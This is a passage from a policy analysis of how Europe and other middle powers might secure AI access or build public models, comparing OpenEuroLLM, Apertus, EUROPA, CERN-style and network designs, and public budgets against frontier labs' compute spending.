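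The contract also wouldn't bind the American government, on whose orders Anthropic cut Europeans off in June. A European host could punish the company for following American law, but that wouldn't oblige Washington to change the law. If the host had the right to take over the chips, it could still run open-weight models in the large data centre on its territory, which would be useful insurance but wouldn't provide access to frontier models.

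The group wants willing EU countries to use their position in the chip supply chain to put pressure on Washington itself. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and American chip designers depend on them. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, doubts that this position has helped so far. He argues that ASML has brought Europe more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. He thinks a coalition might do better by pooling ASML with South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, which nobody has seriously tried. Brookings would rather not use these assets as threats, since that could start the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

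### Caffarra's reply

Leicht has since extended the bargain to manufacturing. The competition economist Caffarra (2026) summarises his argument in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. American laboratories would provide the models, and European manufacturers would provide industrial data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. Neither side could easily cheat, because each would need the other.

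Caffarra thinks this would make Europe more dependent. A model that helps run a factory has to take in its processes, trade secrets, prices and customer contracts. Once the factory relies on that model and its cloud service, leaving becomes very expensive. The supplier can then raise its price or change its terms, because the side with better alternatives gets most of the gain in any negotiation. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she compares this with app stores. Apple and Google needed apps, but with two million apps and only two stores, no single developer had much power over either company.

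The comparison fits individual manufacturers well. An American laboratory may need European factories in general, but it can do without any particular one. Governments would be in a stronger position if they negotiated for all the manufacturers together, as the access plans propose. Caffarra answers that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. That seems too sweeping, since companies routinely rely on long supply contracts. Her argument is most convincing where the customer can't switch suppliers. A manufacturer can reduce that risk by testing a second model and keeping its data in a form that both models can use.

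Her alternative is for Europe to build its own "stack", the layers of technology from data centres up to applications. She agrees that Europe needs far more computing power, but asks why American cloud companies should own what she regards as essential infrastructure. She points out that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the leading American ones and that European companies already use them widely. Building a European stack doesn't necessarily require a public laboratory. European-owned data centres running open-weight models would be closer to the Galileo design, though their owners could also be private European companies.

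### Using open models well

A cheaper approach is to let others pay to train models and concentrate on using AI. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argued in 2024 that applications below the frontier need far less computing and investment, and could raise productivity across many industries. Caudron wants Europe to aim for the most useful models instead of the most powerful ones. Under this approach, public money would go to training staff, preparing data and redesigning services, and a ministry could replace its model whenever a better one came out.

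Leicht makes a related argument against "fast followers", developers that stay a few months behind the frontier. If the United States withholds models that are vital to a country's economy and security, a weaker domestic model won't replace them. If it doesn't, the country can import better models and save the cost of developing its own. This is a serious problem for every design in which a public body trains a good general-purpose model without trying to lead, including Apertus, and for the Airbus-style company until it catches up.

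But the two cases leave out June, when access disappeared and then came back. A model a few months behind the leaders could have kept most services running in the meantime. Leicht also concedes that followers slightly weaken American bargaining power and let organisations train a model privately on sensitive data.

A ministry that has already downloaded an open-weight model has nearly all of this, whoever made the model. A public follower is therefore worth having mainly if other developers stop releasing new models. That could happen, as Nič reports that China, a major source of open-weight models, is considering restrictions on its own models. A government that relies on open-weight models could prepare by funding a small team able to retrain and repair existing ones, which would cost much less than a new institution.

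As Dubach points out in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, users who download open weights still depend on cloud services, updates and advanced chips.

### Pooling public purchases

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other allies use their public purchasing to create a market for one another's AI suppliers. The commitments would be binding and reciprocal. For instance, a European rail network might have to consider Japanese control systems, and Japanese hospitals might have to consider European diagnostic software. Suppliers would gain a reliable first customer, income they could borrow against, and data from real use.

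The Brookings plan concentrates on physical and industrial AI, where American companies are less dominant than in chatbots. China is the main competitor there, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so allied companies would lose if they competed on price. The plan therefore focuses on areas where the buyer cares who controls the system, such as hospitals, power grids, ports and telecommunications. For example, a regulator may refuse a Chinese controller in a water system, however cheap it is.

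Japan's Noetra project is the proposed starting point. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and other machines. Noetra also shows the limits of the plan, because its computing cluster will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

The best argument for pooled purchasing is that suppliers have to deliver something that hospitals and rail operators will use, while a laboratory can spend years on models nobody wants. Governments also need many of these systems. But reciprocity would be difficult to maintain because each government would want its own companies to win a fair share of the contracts, and the coalition could end up with the kind of work-sharing that slowed Galileo.

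Brookings also expects a credible allied effort to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existing European and national funds can provide. Such an effort wouldn't rule out public model-building, because the allies would share major training runs and some basic research, leaving applications to companies and national governments. The organization managing those runs might closely resemble Tan and colleagues' Public AI Company.

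Any such coalition might displease Washington. Pax Silica is an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter may never have been sent, and its immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover an alliance of middle powers.

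### What it would take to own a frontier model

Leicht's *The Moonshot* asks what governments would have to accept if they decided that none of these alternatives was safe enough. The price is about $500 billion over four years, most of it from national treasuries. Private investors in these countries could not carry a project of that size. The public would own the resulting company and could sell part of it later, which Leicht calls an Airbus model. The other conditions are at least as demanding:

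- **A coalition that holds together.** Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their security ties to the United States. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure in a form they couldn't take back.
- **A company run like an American laboratory.** It would absorb teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere but not keep their structures. It would hire experienced researchers from American companies and match their pay, partly to learn those companies' methods.
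- **Existing public supercomputers.** Governments would take them away from the scientists who use them now, so that the new company could start work before its own data centres were ready.
- **American chips and AI agents.** The company would need both at first. If Washington stopped the sale of chips, the coalition would hold back chip-making machines and materials in return.
- **Support at home.** Leicht sets aside $80 billion for lower energy bills, payments to regions that host data centres, and help for people who lose out.
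- **A protected market.** Governments might have to push their own companies to use the model even when American ones were available.

If all this went well, Leicht expects the company to release a frontier model about two years after its launch.

The condition about chips conflicts with the access strategy. A government can threaten to withhold ASML's machines to protect its own project or to secure American models, but it would be hard to do both. Leicht accepts that the project would use up some of the coalition's best bargaining assets. Building a frontier model would therefore be expensive and also make the main alternative harder.

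Leicht expects governments to refuse a joint frontier project, and falls back on access deals and wider use of AI. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a podcast summary, presents him as a supporter of the project, but in the essay he writes that some readers will take it as a plan and others as proof that the idea can't work. He is firmer that a project too small to reach the frontier would not protect anyone from a cut-off, and he thinks the European Commission has repeatedly reduced good ideas, including the gigafactories and the Frontier AI Initiative, to that size.

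### Policies for four futures

The choice among these strategies depends heavily on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, where Leicht also works, sort the possibilities by how fast the leading models improve and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

Fast progress with a large gap produces the scenario called "Chokepoint World". In it, more computing power keeps bringing large gains, companies find ways to stop others from distilling their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States then has the means and a reason to restrict access. Of the other scenarios, "Tiered Access" presumably matches slow progress with a large gap, "Transform or Die" fast progress with a small gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small gap.

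Winter-Levy and colleagues find that one policy, holding a position in the supply chain that others can't easily replace, is valuable in almost every future. It helps most in the scenarios that are worst for middle powers. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. The Centre for Future Generations also looked for policies that would work across different scenarios. Its list includes stronger leverage in semiconductors and a high-security European data centre, which it includes because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

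A public frontier developer does badly on this test. If the gap is small, governments would be paying for something they could get almost free. If it is large, they would most need their own model but find it hardest to catch up, because they couldn't distil the leaders' models and might not be able to buy enough chips. A smaller public body that owned computing centres and knew how to adapt models would be useful in more scenarios.

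### Three disputed facts

The June cut-off is the main evidence on how reliable foreign access is, and people draw different lessons from it. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Grimm and a co-author expect future American restrictions to be more narrowly targeted, and think the US has no more control over models than over other software. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect tighter limits if models gain much stronger cyber and military abilities. Both could be right, since ordinary businesses might rarely lose a service while foreign governments permanently go without the strongest models.

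In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, according to Dubach. A gap that short makes the open-weight strategy realistic for most purposes. But the estimate can't fully account for models that companies haven't released, and four months will mean a larger difference in ability if progress speeds up.

The least certain point is how much value depends on having the best model. The Transformative AI group notes that customers pay a hundred times as much for leading American models as for those of Europe's fast follower. This suggests that quality matters a lot, but the American companies also have better-known products and larger sales teams. Revenue also excludes most of the value of open-weight models, because people can run them without paying the developer. A reply to the 2031 scenario, also titled *Europe 2031*,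 describes an equally plausible future in which advances leak so quickly that access to the newest models hardly matters.

How much it matters to have the newest model probably depends on the use. A model from four months ago can translate a letter or summarise a medical file about as well as its user needs, but a cybersecurity agency may have to defend against attackers who have the newest one. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months just to get a promise of access to Mythos.

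## One laboratory or a network of partners

Governments that decide to build models despite these objections must choose how widely to spread the work. CAIRNE attributes CERN's success partly to physical concentration, while the Commission's RAISE is a virtual institute. In its pure form, a single laboratory puts staff, machines and control of the research into one organisation with a narrow task, such as training one family of models. In a network, many institutions keep their own staff and computers but share a broad mandate, such as better AI for every European language.

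These features don't have to go together. One director can run teams in several cities, and a laboratory with all its staff in one building can rent chips in five countries. The Centre for Future Generations' plan combines a central hub with outside partners. It therefore makes more sense to ask which tasks need to be in one place than to choose between a single laboratory and a network.

### What one laboratory does better

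The choices developers make in a large training run affect one another. They have to decide which texts to use, how to split them into tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), how to design the network and how quickly to adjust its weights. Some mistakes appear only at full scale, when thousands of expensive chips are already running. Data and hardware specialists then have to work out the problem together, preferably the same day. Supporters of a single laboratory use the term "critical mass" for having enough specialists in one team that the right person is usually available.

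Building a public AI model can take fairly few people. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, credit about 100 people with the Swiss public model of that name, but the core team had 17 members, all from two universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich.

A single laboratory can also follow one research plan and change it quickly. A network of twenty partners has 190 possible pairs to coordinate, and each partner has its own employer, deadlines and favourite method. If the plan changes halfway through, the laboratory's director can move staff to the new work, while a consortium may have to renegotiate each partner's tasks and funding.

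Security is also easier at a single laboratory, because every site with a copy of an unreleased model is another place to steal it from. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach across twenty sites would be 33%. This matters much less for a body that plans to publish its weights. It would still have to stop outsiders from tampering with the training data or the code, but it wouldn't have to guard the finished model forever.

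### What a network does better

Parliaments are more willing to fund a project that employs people in their own country, as Airbus's work share showed. A network can also recruit researchers who won't move. A professor in Prague with a permanent post and children at school may give two days a week to a shared project but turn down a five-year contract in Paris.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a large pool of available talent, with 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. But "coming from" includes people who left years ago for American companies. Getting them back would probably take a well-funded laboratory with a lot of chips, so the figure supports a single laboratory at least as much as a network.

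Language coverage is a better reason to spread the work. National institutes have the archives, the legal permission to use them and the native speakers who notice when a fluent answer is wrong. A central team could hire a few speakers of Estonian or Maltese, but it couldn't easily replace an institute that has collected texts in either language for decades.

The remaining argument is that a network loses less from one wrong bet. This is true only if the partners pursue different ideas. A consortium of twenty institutions that trains one model together has made one bet, and has more people to consult before changing it. Germany's SPRIND spreads its risk by funding compact teams that each follow their own plan. Ten teams from five countries began work in its Next Frontier AI competition in July 2026, and each can receive up to €26.5 million (SPRIND, 2026). The competition's €125 million would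 pay for fewer than five full awards, so most of the teams will have to drop out along the way. Governments can therefore make several bets without asking any one team to work as a network.

### How CERN divides the work

Only part of CERN's work is concentrated in one laboratory, though people cite it as the great example of concentration. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, which form a single connected system near Geneva. Collaborations of universities and research institutes build and run the large experiments that use them. The two biggest collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, each have roughly 200 member institutions in 40 or more countries. A university in one country might make a layer of sensors, another might write the software that reads them, and both send people to Geneva to install the parts. Each collaboration elects its own leader, and its members pay for most of the detector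 from their own countries' research budgets.

CERN also avoids relying on a single detector design. Its ATLAS and CMS experiments look for many of the same particles with different detectors, and separate teams analyse the results. Both experiments found the Higgs boson and announced it on the same day in July 2012, so physicists had an independent check from the start.

The data analysis is even more widely spread, over about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. Each particle collision is a separate event, so a centre in Bologna can process its batch without waiting for results from one in Taipei. Pre-training is harder to divide this way because each adjustment to a model's weights builds on the one before, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. The training run is therefore the part of AI most like CERN's accelerator, while testing and adapting an existing model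 are most like its experiments.

CERN can keep its partners working together because physicists have no comparable collider elsewhere. An AI laboratory would have similar authority over its partners only if its model or its computers were good enough for them to want to use.

### The record of shared AI projects

Five projects show how different degrees of sharing have worked so far.

| Project | Who does the work | Resources | Largest model | Release | Known use |
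|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 universities, companies and computing centres | €37.4 million, plus supercomputer time | 9 billion parameters | December 2026 | Too new to judge |
| Apertus | Mainly two Swiss universities and the national computing centre | University budgets and a public supercomputer | 70 billion parameters | September 2025; version 1.5 in July 2026 | Over 4 million downloads and at least 70 deployments |
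| Public AI Inference Utility | A small non-profit with computers in several countries | Charitable grants and donated chips | Trains none | Online since September 2025 | No public user count found |
| EUROPA | The Italian company Domyn and two German institutes | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing for a year | About 500 billion parameters planned | Due in 2027 | None yet |
| Trillion Parameter Consortium | Laboratories and computing centres worldwide | Members' own budgets | No joint model found | None found | Shared research |

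Among the projects that train models, **OpenEuroLLM** is the purest example of a network. Charles University in Prague coordinates its 20 members, and AMD's Silo AI co-leads the project. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* lists the members and gives the budget, only part of which the EU pays. The coordinator, Jan Hajič, says in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that making a public multilingual model "within a large consortium" is challenging. He gives much of the credit to the core partners and says the project still needs more computing power.

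OpenEuroLLM's first official model, Prelude 9B, came out in early December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 80% of them English, mathematics and code. It does well against other open models on multilingual tests. But it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, so it can't yet serve as a chatbot. A version suitable for chat should follow within weeks, and a 32-billion-parameter model is under way. The consortium has been unusually open about how it made Prelude. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, thinks this makes a real difference to companies that have to check where a model's data came from.

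OpenEuroLLM is a network of partners, but it trained Prelude on one machine, the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, using 1,024 GPUs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10^23 operations for Prelude. Those GPUs could do that in around two months. The project began 22 months before Prelude's release, so most of that time must have gone on other things, such as preparing data, writing software and waiting for computers.

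Not all of that was overhead, since OpenEuroLLM also released datasets, small reference models in many languages and evaluation tools. It put copies of its data on several European supercomputers so that other teams wouldn't have to collect it again. A network can do this kind of work well because one partner can complete a Finnish dataset without waiting for another to complete a German one.

But smaller or more focused groups have trained larger models. A separate EU-funded project released a 22-billion-parameter model in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*. *EuroLLM-22B (2026)* reports results competitive with other models of that size, in 35 languages. The Latvian company Tilde trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. Consortia can train larger models too. Soofi's *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models* describes a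 30-billion-parameter model from a group of German institutes and start-ups. The group trained it mostly on German and English and is testing it with industrial partners before any general release.

**Apertus** is also a collaboration, but a much tighter one. EPFL and ETH Zurich lead it, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which ETH Zurich runs, provides the computers. Its larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 GPUs. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, nearly 12 times as many as for Prelude. The Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, began in December 2023 and took about as long as OpenEuroLLM to release its first large model.

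The comparison favours the tighter team, but computing power may explain more of the difference than the number of partners. The Swiss team had a new national supercomputer and a computing centre inside the project, while OpenEuroLLM had to apply for time on machines that others controlled. This difference is itself partly organisational, since a laboratory with its own computer doesn't have to apply for time. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and that not everyone agrees with this. Apertus has no single project budget to compare with OpenEuroLLM's, but if its main run lasted three months on 4,096 chips, the computing alone would be worth about €18 million at €2 per chip-hour.

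People use Apertus mostly for tasks where openness or Swiss languages matter. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it. Journalists at Bajour, a Basel news site, use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts (CSCS, 2026). AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what was in the training data.

But downloads are a poor measure of regular use, and performance is still a problem. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes the model and uses it widely, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, hadn't used it for any client, mainly because its answers strayed too far from their sources. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".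 So Apertus shows that a concentrated public team can make a useful model, but not that it can reach the frontier.

The **Public AI Inference Utility** lets people around the world use Apertus and other open models through a website, but doesn't train any models. In a column for the Taipei Times, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan explain that a question to Apertus might go to a computer in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility*, software sends each question to whichever donated machines can answer it. Answering questions is easy to spread across sites because one machine, or a small group, can answer a question alone. If the Norwegian computers fail, the Swiss ones can take over.

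The funding looks less robust than the technology. The Utility relies on advertising subsidies and donated GPU time, and donors can take their chips back when they need them. That is tolerable for a free chatbot but not for a hospital that relies on the service. Public AI, the organisation behind the Utility, has grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, and hopes for government money later. The Utility also isn't an independent test of the Airbus proposal, because Tan co-wrote that proposal and co-founded Metagov, the non-profit that sponsors Public AI.

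The Commission moved towards concentration with **EUROPA**. Its earlier Large AI Grand Challenge divided the prize among four companies, while the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026, had one winner. Under the rules in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, a private company had to lead, and applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced the result on 19 June. The model will be open and cover all 24 official EU languages. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a summary of press reports for a Taiwanese news site, names the members as Domyn and two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation.

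Domyn has already made models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Computing power is a greater worry than experience. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) asks for a model that will outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks, and offers up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. EuroHPC's first eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, and JUPITER has another 24,000, so 2.5% would be about 1,400 chips. If each matched Nvidia's H100, together they could do a little over 10^25 operations in a year, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Better methods now get more from each operation, but EUROPA's compact structure won't make up for such a large shortage of chips.

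The **Trillion Parameter Consortium** is the loosest of the five. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Japan's RIKEN, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and dozens of other organisations launched it in November 2023 to develop very large models for science. Members share methods, data and tests, but mostly build models separately, as Argonne does with AuroraGPT. The post on the OECD's site presents the consortium as proof that international cooperation on AI works and could eventually support frontier development. Cooperation does seem to work for shared research, but the claim about frontier development needs different evidence, because the consortium doesn't appear to have trained a large model jointly.

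### Gaia-X and ITER

Gaia-X shows the risk of a broad mandate. The German and French governments presented it in 2020, with 22 founding companies and organisations, as a way to make Europe less dependent on American cloud providers. The founders planned a set of common rules that would let customers combine services from different providers and move their data between them, but many people expected a European cloud service.

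Gaia-X's membership grew to more than 300 within about two years and came to include Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei. Only European companies could sit on the board, but foreign ones could join the working groups that wrote the technical rules. The French cloud company Scaleway, one of the founders, left in November 2021 because it thought the project had lost its purpose. Gaia-X produced standards and a labelling scheme, and some industrial data networks use its work, but it didn't noticeably reduce the American companies' share of the European market.

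The members' interests were too far apart for it to do that. A small European provider wanted customers to leave Amazon, which wanted to keep them. The members could agree on a technical standard but hardly on the original political aim. A public AI network would face the same problem if it admitted companies that sell competing models and gave them all a say in what to build.

Unlike Gaia-X, ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has one site and a precise task. Its seven members (the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) signed the agreement in 2006. They hoped to start the machine in 2016, but under the plan announced in 2024, research operation starts in 2034. Construction was originally expected to cost about €5 billion, and most estimates are now above €20 billion.

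Part of the delay comes from building something that nobody has built before, and the pandemic added to it. But the members also made the project harder to manage. They contribute mostly finished parts instead of money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. Europe and South Korea, for example, are both making sections of the same steel vessel. Some sections arrived with edges that didn't match the design, so workers couldn't weld them together as planned, and repairs took years. The central organisation was responsible for assembling the reactor, but national agencies held the contracts with the manufacturers. After a critical management review in 2013, members gave the director-general more authority and a reserve fund.

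A single site isn't enough if the budget and contracts are still spread out. CERN's members mostly pay for the accelerators in cash, and CERN decides what to buy. Its experiments, like ITER, rely on parts from many countries, but they have generally managed well, perhaps because the universities that make the parts also want to use the detectors.

### Which tasks to keep together

Pre-training is the clearest case for concentrating work at one site. The chips exchange data constantly, which makes it hard to split a training run between supercomputers. OpenEuroLLM and the Swiss team each used a single supercomputer, even though OpenEuroLLM had access to several.

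Some newer training methods let groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way, using computers on three continents. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on a related approach in which each country's data stays on its own machines. If these methods work for much larger models, governments could pool their computers without moving them, though they would still need one team to decide what to train.

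Security probably belongs with pre-training, because weights are easier to protect when there are fewer copies. None of the five projects tests this, since they all publish their models or plan to and have had little reason to guard the weights.

Adaptation is easy to share if the weights are open. AI Singapore didn't need to join the Swiss project to adapt Apertus. In July 2026, the European Commission's translators released a model for EU institutions. Slator reports that they built it on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and trained it further on EU texts in all 24 official languages. These examples support the Airbus proposal's split between shared pre-training and national adaptation. In their column, Taylor and Tan say the split would let participating laboratories move up to 70% of their pre-training money to other work, but don't explain how they arrived at the figure.

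Only some of the later training can be spread among partners. An Estonian institute is well suited to teaching a model legal Estonian, but teaching it to reason through long problems or use software reliably takes large amounts of computing and the same close teamwork as pre-training. Apertus is weakest in these areas, so a central laboratory that stopped work after pre-training would leave its partners with the hardest part.

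Partners can also share the work of data collection and evaluation, as OpenEuroLLM's datasets and tests show. Evaluation benefits from some independence, because a laboratory that designs its own tests may start training its models to do well on them. But someone at the centre has to decide which data goes into the final mix, because every partner will want more of its own language.

The evidence that separate teams can share work on a model is much stronger than the evidence that a single team should pre-train it. Several teams without a common employer have adapted, hosted and tested the same open models, so this clearly works. The case for a single pre-training team rests on a technical constraint and a few projects that differed in money, computers and goals as well as structure, and none of those projects came close to the frontier. The companies that did are concentrated, but they also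 have far more chips than any public project, so their success doesn't show how much the structure matters.

EFAI will soon have to deal with this. If its seven countries split the planned 100 million GPU-hours a year equally, and each spread its share evenly over the year on its own machines, each would supply about 1,600 chips at a time, well under half the number the Swiss used for Apertus. A country with a large enough machine could make its share much more useful for training by lending 4,000 chips for five months instead. EFAI's founders could write that into the agreement and let the countries with smaller computers provide the time for testing and adaptation.

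## Whether a public body can afford to keep up

EFAI's seven countries have a total of 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. The leading American companies have far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's main AI laboratory just under 1 million, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, about 615,000. The estimates are rough, especially for DeepMind, which could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. But if EFAI's chips are as fast as H100s, OpenAI had about 150 times as many.

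The Centre for Future Generations' plan comes much closer. Its 400,000 chips would supply about 3.5 billion GPU-hours a year, 35 times EFAI's amount. The chips are newer than H100s, so together they would equal roughly 900,000 of them. That would have roughly matched the computing OpenAI had for developing models in 2025, when about half of its total went to answering users.

The computing capacity the Centre planned to buy wouldn't match OpenAI's now. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. If its capacity grows as fast as its spending, it will end the year with the equivalent of about 5.2 million H100s, nearly six times the Centre's plan.

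### Budgets in days of Anthropic's spending

Anthropic's costs are unusually clear because it had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. In the third quarter of 2026, it had $17 billion in revenue and $17.5 billion in operating expenses, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The investment research firm Sacra attributes $9.86 billion of those expenses to compute and infrastructure, or about $107 million a day. The table shows how long each public budget would last at that rate, assuming $1.15 to the euro, $1.30 to the pound and $1.25 to the Swiss franc.

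| Body | Budget per year | In dollars | Time for Anthropic to spend it on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Corporation | £50 million | $65 million | 15 hours |
| EFAI, with its computing valued at €2 an hour | €360 million | $410 million | 4 days |
| The real CERN | 1.23 billion francs | $1.5 billion | 2 weeks |
| The Centre's CERN for AI | €10.5 billion | $12 billion | Nearly 4 months |
| Leicht's frontier project | $125 billion | $125 billion | Just over 3 years |

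Tan and colleagues give no annual budget for their Airbus-style company, but they allow $2 billion for one leading model, which would cover Anthropic's spending for 19 days.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public bodies, because much of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers. Even so, only Leicht's project has a budget on the companies' scale. Its $125 billion a year exceeds the combined total of about $90 billion for OpenAI's 2026 compute budget and Anthropic's latest annual rate.

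Renting the EU's gigafactories to a public developer wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, slightly more than the €30 billion the EU hopes to raise for all seven sites.

Staff numbers are much closer. Anthropic had 4,155 employees in February 2026, according to a company profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues. The Centre's institution would have 3,000, the British AI Corporation 500, and EFAI perhaps 320 if it paid staff an average of €500,000.

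### What happens to a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, the same rate the Centre for Future Generations has used. That multiplies the cost by about 43 over three years. A public body that could pay for one frontier training run in its first year could pay for only one forty-third of a run three years later on the same budget. If its budget doubled every year, it could still pay for less than a fifth of a run.

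The result depends heavily on the growth rate. An older estimate of 2.4-fold a year, based on models from 2016 to 2024, gives a share of one-fourteenth. Anthropic's total compute spending is growing fourfold a year, which would give one sixty-fourth. Growth will probably slow at some point, because the world's investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But even the lowest of these rates would leave a public body with a fixed budget far behind within one parliamentary term.

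Construction time makes this worse. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and at 3.5-fold growth a year, training costs rise twelvefold in that time. If a government approved a data centre to match today's leaders, it would be well behind by the time it opened. More or less the same would have happened to the Centre's 2024 plan if the EU had adopted it.

EFAI faces a slightly different problem because governments have promised it GPU-hours instead of money. Chips improve, so a fixed sum buys about 49% more computing power each year, but an hour on the same chip always provides the same amount of computation. The computation used in frontier training is growing fivefold a year. Unless governments move EFAI to newer machines, after three years its hours will therefore cover only 1/125 as much of a frontier training run as they did at the start. The founders could avoid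 part of this decline by promising an amount of computation, to be supplied on whatever chips are current.

EFAI would also start well behind. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that. At that rate, EFAI's annual allocation of 100 million hours would provide about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows about, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, so EFAI would need three and a half years of its entire allocation to repeat it. If the trend continues, the largest runs will be about 25 times as large as Grok 4's by mid-2027, when EFAI is due to be operating.

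### How far behind a cheaper developer would be

A developer can match an existing model for less than the leader spent on it. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, better training methods and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality about threefold each year. Cheaper computing cuts it by a further factor of 1.49, so the cost of matching an existing model falls about 4.5-fold a year.

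Suppose a public body can spend $100 million on a training run when a frontier run costs $2 billion. A year earlier, the frontier run would have cost about $570 million, and repeating it now would cost about $130 million. So the body can afford a model slightly more than a year behind the leaders. Three years later, the same $100 million would buy one about two and a half years behind. The body's models would keep getting better, but the gap would grow by about five and a half months a year.

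This is a rough model. It assumes that the follower learns the leaders' methods as soon as the leaders use them, which is optimistic because companies keep many of their methods secret. But it also ignores distillation, which may help explain why open-weight models were only about four months behind in June 2026.

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and Chinese developers spend far more than EFAI could. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That would be around $10 billion a year, or less than $2 billion each on average, though some have rich parent companies. Staying a few months behind the frontier therefore seems to cost billions of dollars a year, but not tens of billions.

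### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that middle powers can reach the frontier without spending as much as those already there. Its 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and CAIRNE's chair, Holger Hoos, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published it. The paper calls for a partnership with a few central facilities, flexible membership and leaders who can act without waiting for every government to agree.

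Their first argument is for pooled pre-training, in which governments share the one-off cost of training a model and each pays to run it for its own users. If ten countries split a $2 billion training run equally, each pays $200 million. This is a good reason to train one model instead of ten, but sharing cuts each country's cost only once. At 3.5-fold annual growth, training costs rise tenfold in about 22 months, and each country's share would then equal the original $2 billion.

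The second argument is that the partnership should look for progress where scale matters less. Abecassis and colleagues think further gains in reasoning may require new algorithms, and want many small exploratory projects alongside a few large training runs. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the leaders with much less money. They also note that Meta has struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, which they attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers. Meta's difficulty suggests that money isn't enough, though it doesn't show that a developer can do without it.

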